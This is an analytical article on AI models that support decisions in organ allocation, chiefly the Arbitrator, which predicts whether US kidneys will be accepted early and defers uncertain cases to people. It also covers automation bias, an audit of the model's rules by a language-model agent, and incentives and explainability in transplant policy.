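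In the next wave, NHSBT instead kept making named offers to urgent patients, while centres suspended their non-urgent patients from the list. Centres could consider a liver for a non-urgent patient only after it had been declined for every urgent patient. Four centres closed temporarily for adult transplants in December 2020 and January 2021, and two of them transferred some urgent patients elsewhere. Most centres returned their non-urgent patients to the list on 6 April 2021, except those with variant syndromes, who had to wait until later that month.

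## Models that hand uncertain cases back to people

By the time ten centres have refused a kidney, hours of the limited time for transplanting it have passed. A model that predicted those refusals would let staff look for a willing centre from the start, but whenever it was wrong, patients near the top of the match run would needlessly lose an offer. Deferral is one way to limit that harm. The model makes a recommendation only when the evidence is clear enough and passes the rest of the cases to a person or another model.

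In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) describe the Arbitrator, a system for US kidneys that hands uncertain cases back to people. They tested it on past records, not live offers.

### How the Arbitrator works

The Arbitrator predicts whether a centre will accept a kidney for one of the first 100 patients on the match run. If acceptance is likely, it recommends keeping to the ranked order. If not, it recommends considering out-of-sequence placement.

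The cut-off of 100 is a rough sign that a kidney will be hard to place. Of the kidneys with a KDPI below 85% that centres eventually accepted, 92% were accepted by that point. Of all kidneys still unplaced at that point, 58% were eventually discarded, compared with 20% at the start of the match run. The count includes patients whom automatic filters bypassed, so a kidney can reach place 100 after far fewer than 100 deliberate refusals.

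Two models make the prediction. One is a decision tree, which sorts each kidney into a single group through a series of questions, such as whether the KDPI is above 41.5%. The other is a set of 80 rules taken from a random forest, a large collection of such trees. For each group and rule, Pollack and colleagues used a separate set of records to calculate the share of matching kidneys that had been accepted within 100 places, with a 99% confidence interval. If a kidney matches several rules, its interval is wide enough to cover all of theirs. If it matches none, it gets an uninformative interval from 0 to 1.

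Each model recommends an action only if its whole interval lies on one side of a threshold. The Arbitrator follows the two models when they agree. If only one makes a recommendation, it follows that one. It defers to a person if neither makes a recommendation or if the two contradict each other.

### Where the threshold comes from

The threshold depends on two costs. Keeping a hard-to-place kidney on the match run costs 1, because the kidney may go to waste. Taking an easily placed kidney off it costs β, because patients lose their turn unnecessarily. If p is the chance of acceptance within 100 places, the expected cost of keeping to the order is 1 − p and the expected cost of leaving it is βp. The two are equal when

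1 − p = βp, so p = 1 / (1 + β)

Above that value it is cheaper to keep to the order, and below it, to leave.

Pollack and colleagues mainly use β = 0.5, which treats a risk of waste as twice as bad as an unnecessary bypass and sets the threshold at two-thirds. For a kidney with a 60% chance of early acceptance, the expected penalty is 0.4 for keeping it on the match run and 0.3 for removing it. The rule therefore favours removal, even though most such kidneys would have been accepted in the normal order. With β = 1, the threshold is one-half and the same kidney stays.

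The table applies both values to intervals that Pollack and colleagues published.

| Kidney | Tree's interval | Rule set's interval | β = 0.5 (threshold 0.667) | β = 1 (threshold 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDPI above 90.5%, over 20% of filters scarred | 0.032–0.067 | 0.023–0.057 | Leave | Leave |
| KDPI 78.5–90.5%, at most 10% of filters scarred, donated by 2019 | 0.499–0.663 | 0–1 | Leave | Defer |
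| KDPI 60.5–78.5%, over 10% of filters scarred | 0.505–0.675 | 0.311–0.414 | Leave | Defer |
| KDPI 27.5–43.5%, creatinine 2.6–3.8 mg/dL | 0.557–0.786 | 0.788–0.882 | Keep | Keep |
| KDPI up to 41.5%, fibrosis of 10% or more | 0.486–0.710 | 0–1 | Defer | Defer |

The medical evidence is the same in both columns, but two kinds of kidney that leave the match run automatically at β = 0.5 would be referred to a person for a decision at β = 1. For the kidney with a KDPI of 60.5–78.5%, the two models contradict each other once the threshold drops. Raising β from 0.5 to just 0.51 would defer the kidney with a KDPI of 78.5–90.5%. Across the values Pollack and colleagues tried, the Arbitrator deferred most often when β was near 1.

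The value of β has to be chosen, because it can't be derived from medical records. Pollack and colleagues suggest that studies of clinicians and OPO staff could inform the choice. Patients who would lose organ offers have at least as strong a claim to be consulted as clinicians and staff do.

The formula also assumes that the faster route always places a hard-to-place kidney taken off the match run. Suppose it places only a share s of those kidneys. The expected loss from leaving the match run becomes βp + (1 − s)(1 − p), and the threshold becomes s / (s + β). If the faster route places half of them, the threshold at β = 0.5 falls from two-thirds to one-half, the same effect as doubling β. Nobody has measured s, so even people who agreed on β wouldn't know where to put the threshold.

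### Confident about the group, wrong about the kidney

Pollack and colleagues trained the models on kidneys from 2016 to 2019 and from 2023 to mid-2025, leaving out the pandemic years. They held back 21,574 kidneys for the final test. Centres had accepted 65.5% of these within 100 places. The Arbitrator resolved 20,181 of the test kidneys (93.5%) and deferred 1,393 (6.5%). Neither model made a recommendation for 1,043 of the deferred kidneys, and the two models gave conflicting recommendations for the remaining 350.

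The comparison model, XGBoost, adds up the results of many small trees and is too complex for a person to read.

| Which model made a recommendation | Kidneys | Arbitrator's accuracy | XGBoost's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, in agreement | 17,121 | 84.9% | 85.3% |
| Tree only | 1,689 | 56.5% | 65.8% |
| Rule set only | 1,371 | 60.6% | 65.3% |
| Neither, or in conflict | 1,393 | Deferred | 70.4% |

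Overall, the Arbitrator was right for 80.2% of kidneys, compared with 74.4% for a simple rule that kept every kidney with a KDPI of 85% or less on the match run. But the 80.2% includes the deferred kidneys, and XGBoost decided all of those in place of a human expert. The test therefore doesn't measure how well people would handle the cases the Arbitrator deferred.

The Arbitrator also seems to defer the wrong cases. XGBoost did worse on the kidneys that only one model had resolved than on the deferred ones, which suggests that the resolved ones were harder. This is probably because a confidence interval describes a group's average. If centres accepted 60% of a large group early, the interval around that figure may be narrow and lie entirely below two-thirds. The Arbitrator will then recommend removing every kidney in the group, which is the wrong prediction for 60% of them.

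At β = 0.5 the system deliberately accepts some unnecessary bypasses to avoid waste, so low accuracy on these kidneys isn't necessarily a failure. But XGBoost also had a lower average cost on them under the researchers' own weights. If the Arbitrator had acted only when both models agreed, the overall average cost would have fallen from 0.143 to 0.135, and the share of kidneys deferred would have risen from 6.5% to 20.6%. This stricter version looks better for patients at risk of being bypassed, but staff would have to review about three times as many kidneys. The estimated reduction in average cost again depends on XGBoost doing the reviewing.

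### How people respond to a deferral

Tests like this one usually assume that a person who receives a deferred case will decide as if no AI were involved. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues checked that assumption with 259 US hospital clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). Each clinician read cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat the patient for pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some saw all of a model's predictions. For others, the software hid predictions that were likely to mislead and displayed the message "the model defers to you".

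| What clinicians saw on the affected decisions | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Misleading predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A deferral message | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferral prevented the unneeded treatments but not the missed ones. The clinicians had acknowledged beforehand that a deferral did not indicate whether the disease was present, but some may still have taken it to mean the disease was absent. Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before missed only slightly more treatments with deferral than without AI, so practice may help, although Jabbour and colleagues did not test that difference for statistical significance.

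The experiment tested deferral under more favourable conditions than it would meet in practice, because the researchers knew the right diagnoses and used them to choose which predictions to hide. Clinicians also saw the model's predictions for some diagnoses and not others, whereas the Arbitrator makes a single recommendation. Still, an OPO coordinator could easily read "deferred" as "doubtful kidney" and start calling centres willing to take it. A trial of the Arbitrator would need to compare staff who see a deferral with staff who see nothing.

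### A flagged kidney is not a saved kidney

The test set included 2,738 discarded kidneys with a KDPI below 85%, and the Arbitrator flagged 1,920 of them (70.1%) for out-of-sequence placement. Extrapolating to the 8,418 kidneys that went unused in 2023, Pollack and colleagues estimate that staff could have targeted about 3,700 for faster placement and potentially saved them.

"Potentially" is an important qualification in that estimate. KDPI leaves out biopsy results, tumours and damaged arteries, so some of those kidneys may have been unusable. Others may have been declined however they were offered. The Arbitrator can't help place these because, as Pollack and colleagues acknowledge, it recommends only whether a kidney should leave the match run, not where it should go.

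Predicting who will take a particular kidney is much harder than predicting whether any of the first 100 candidates will. Martinez, Nasir and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Models for Kidney Offer Acceptance*, trained models on millions of US offers, in which refusals outnumbered acceptances by about 105 to 1. Even a basic model had an AUC of 0.83, mostly because hopeless offers are easy to rank below plausible ones. When the researchers set their best model to find one in ten acceptances, 79% of the acceptances it predicted were refusals. Its predicted acceptances were also right less often for Black candidates than for white ones (25.5% compared with 39.8%). The researchers concluded that such models are not ready for clinical use, and that one obstacle is the lack of data on how people reach these decisions.

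The Arbitrator's published error rates imply that it would have recommended removing about 8,000 of the 21,574 test kidneys (37%) from the match run, including about 2,400 that centres had accepted within 100 places. In 2024, OPOs placed 22.6% of transplanted kidneys out of sequence. The two percentages have different bases, since the test set includes kidneys that nobody transplanted, but at this setting the tool could well increase bypassing, which it was meant to reserve for kidneys that need it.

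### What past decisions can teach

The Arbitrator is trained on whether surgeons accepted a kidney, and has no information about how well the transplant worked. Pollack and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that the decision at issue is how to place the kidney. That is reasonable for predicting delay, but the model therefore treats surgeons' habits as facts about the organ. Early acceptance fell from 71.8% of kidneys in 2016–19 to 57.8% in 2023–25. The researchers included the year of donation as a predictor to allow for such changes, so some rules, like the one for kidneys "donated by 2019" in the table of intervals, can't apply to any kidney donated today.

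Pollack and colleagues also left out 16,056 kidneys from donors with recorded out-of-sequence codes because they wanted to study the normal order. This makes sense for predicting early acceptance, but it means the models learned nothing about what faster placement achieves. If OPOs used the Arbitrator and later retrained it in the same way, the kidneys that staff had removed from the match run would drop out of the data, along with any evidence that removing them had been a mistake.

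Second, the offer records don't show which of a donor's two kidneys a centre accepted. For 23% of donors, the records contained exactly one early acceptance, and the researchers had to infer which kidney it applied to. If both kidneys were transplanted, the researchers labelled both as easy to place, even if the second had reached place 400 on the offer list before a centre accepted it.

### An audit by a language model

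People can read the Arbitrator's rules, so they can check them before anyone acts on them. Pollack and colleagues tried this with an AI agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6. The agent chose 18 research papers and two official documents, then compared them with the 113 rules and groups of rules behind the Arbitrator's recommendations. It proposed keeping 62, referring 43 to physicians and reversing eight.

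If staff followed those proposals, another 2,710 kidneys would go to human review, raising the deferred share of the test set from 6.5% to 19%. The audit referred 32% of the kidneys that one model had resolved but only 10% of those on which both had agreed, so it was more likely to refer the kinds of cases where the Arbitrator was least accurate.

All eight proposed reversals would keep kidneys that the learned rules would remove from the match run. Six concern donors with high creatinine, which can be a sign of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of function that may be temporary. Recent studies suggest that kidneys with this injury often last about as long as others. The other two concern a 10% cut-off for scarred filters, which the agent considered too crude to justify bypassing anyone.

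The six creatinine proposals are less impressive because Pollack and colleagues had told the agent to give priority to that problem. They had also encouraged it to be permissive about keeping and reversing rules, and let it set its own criteria for judging evidence. The agent gave specific reasons for the eight reversals and several referrals, but classified most of the other rules in batches by type. Pollack and colleagues present the audit as exploratory and leave clinical validation for later.

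Some of the reversals also rest on how well kidneys last, whereas the rule concerns whether centres will accept them. One reversal would keep a kidney on the match run if the donor was aged 50 or younger and had a low KDPI and very high creatinine. Centres had accepted such kidneys within 100 places only 7% to 32% of the time. If these kidneys do last well, surgeons should accept more of them, but until surgeons do so, keeping the kidneys in the normal order could lead to more waste. The studies also covered kidneys that surgeons had chosen to transplant, which were probably the better ones. The same rule applies only to donors whose recorded state isn't California, which seems to reflect local practice more than medical fact.

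Physicians who review an audit like this may find it hard to disagree with. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without a language model's advice. Physicians who were right resisted wrong advice 92% of the time if it had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time if it had one. Citations also made physicians much more willing to adopt correct advice. Reviewers who read the cited papers could get that benefit with less risk of accepting wrong advice, which is realistic with only 20 documents and 113 rules.

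### Heart allocation and incentives

A prediction can become wrong because people react to it. Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026) focus on this problem in their position paper, *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*. They argue that OPOs should have no discretion over when to abandon the ranked order for "open offers", which tell several centres at once that an organ is available. A fixed limit, such as a maximum time without a blood supply combined with other factors, should trigger the switch, and machine learning could help to set that limit. The offer should then go out under a published rule, for example to every centre within a certain distance, rather than to a centre that staff choose.

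A fixed limit is easy to audit but takes effect only after time has passed, whereas a model like the Arbitrator could take effect at the start. The two ideas are compatible, because OPTN could publish the Arbitrator's rules and a value for β, and anyone could then check whether an OPO had followed them.

Publishing the rules would also show people how to get the result they want. After the 2018 heart rules gave priority to patients on temporary pumps, the share of transplant patients who had one common type, the balloon pump, rose from 7.0% to 24.9%. Some of those patients may have needed the pump, but such a large increase is hard to explain by medical need alone. OPO staff could similarly influence some of the Arbitrator's inputs, because several of its rules depend on biopsy findings. If a report of scarring allowed a faster placement, an OPO would have a reason to order more biopsies,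 and two biopsies of the same kidney often give different results.

Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues recommend relying less on facts that clinicians can change, auditing random cases and penalising unjustified treatment. One of them, Arman Kilic, consults for the pump makers Abiomed and Abbott, though giving less weight to devices would hardly favour those companies.

Acceptance data can also reflect incentives. US regulators judge transplant centres partly on whether organs are still working after a year, and one of the two annual reporting periods closes in April. Heart centres accepted slightly more offers in May, possibly because they had postponed risky transplants until the new period began, though the increase may have another cause. If the reporting deadline is the cause, a model trained on those decisions would treat differences caused by the deadline as differences between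 hearts.

Incentives can also change quickly. According to the position paper, out-of-sequence allocation fell from 20% in 2024 to 9% by early 2026 under federal scrutiny. The Arbitrator's data end in June 2025, so it may no longer reflect how OPOs and centres behave.

The position paper acknowledges the serious objection that discretion can be a safeguard. A clinician may notice something that no score records, and raising a patient's status may correct a bad rule rather than exploit it. Deferral seems to offer a compromise, with fixed rules for clear cases and human judgement for the rest. But if a deferred kidney goes back to the OPO, the people whose discretion caused the concern will decide the cases that are hardest to audit. An on-call clinician with no stake in the OPO's performance figures would be a better reviewer, if one could respond quickly enough at night.

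### Whether explanations expose mistakes

Reviewers need to be able to tell when a recommendation is wrong, and explanations help with this less than one might expect. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarises a randomised trial in which clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases. A standard model with explanations raised their accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations to the biased model barely helped. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, according to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), which puts the number of clinicians at 457.

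The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the explanations in that trial openly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians could see what the model was using and still didn't recover their accuracy.

Explanations may add little even when the advice is good. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, AI predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy in reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Highlighting the parts of the scan behind each prediction raised it to 88.5%, a further gain that could easily be chance. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* did find a benefit for doctors who weren't radiologists, but it came from correct advice, so it isn't evidence that explanations help people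 catch errors.

*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites research that may explain these results. An explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes checking a recommendation easier than accepting it blindly. A coloured patch on a scan doesn't do this, because the doctor still has to read the scan.

The Arbitrator's rules do better on this test. Two of them cover kidneys donated after 2019 with a KDPI between 41.5% and 60.5%, little scarring and no heart angiogram. The kidney stays on the match run if the donor's creatinine is 1.675 mg/dL or less, and leaves it if the creatinine is between 1.675 and 2.595. A clinician can see in seconds that the recommendation depends on one blood result, then check whether the creatinine is already falling.

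Even readable rules leave out anything the model never considered, such as a torn artery. They can also be accurate without giving the real reason. Pollack and colleagues give the example of a rule based on the donor being shorter than 65 cm, when the real reason may be that the donor is a baby.

### Why a ranking needs more explanation than an offer

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews a debate in which some contributors hold that clinicians don't need a detailed explanation of each recommendation if they are satisfied that the tool is accurate and reliable. That is a fair position for an individual offer, where the patient can agree to let a surgeon consult an opaque model, but patients whom an OPO bypasses on a model's advice don't get that choice.

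Allocation calls for more explanation, even if that means giving up some accuracy, and for a different kind of explanation. Showing which facts lowered one kidney's predicted chance of acceptance doesn't explain to the patient in tenth place why avoiding waste counted twice as much as keeping to the order.

The loss in accuracy may be small. XGBoost was right for 81.5% of the 21,574 test kidneys and the Arbitrator for 80.2%, or roughly 290 fewer. In exchange, OPTN could publish every rule. The version that Pollack and colleagues tested gives up part of this advantage because it sends deferred kidneys to XGBoost, so the patients affected by the most uncertain cases would get the least explanation.

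Kidney exchange is the best counterexample. Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues point out that exchanges replaced simple rules with matching software whose workings clinicians can't follow, and that the transplant community accepted this because the software worked better. But the aim of an exchange is easy to state, and anyone can count the transplants it arranges. Nobody can yet make a similar count for a model that recommends bypassing. Past records show how many of the kidneys it flags went unused, but not how many of those would have been transplanted if they had been placed out of sequence.
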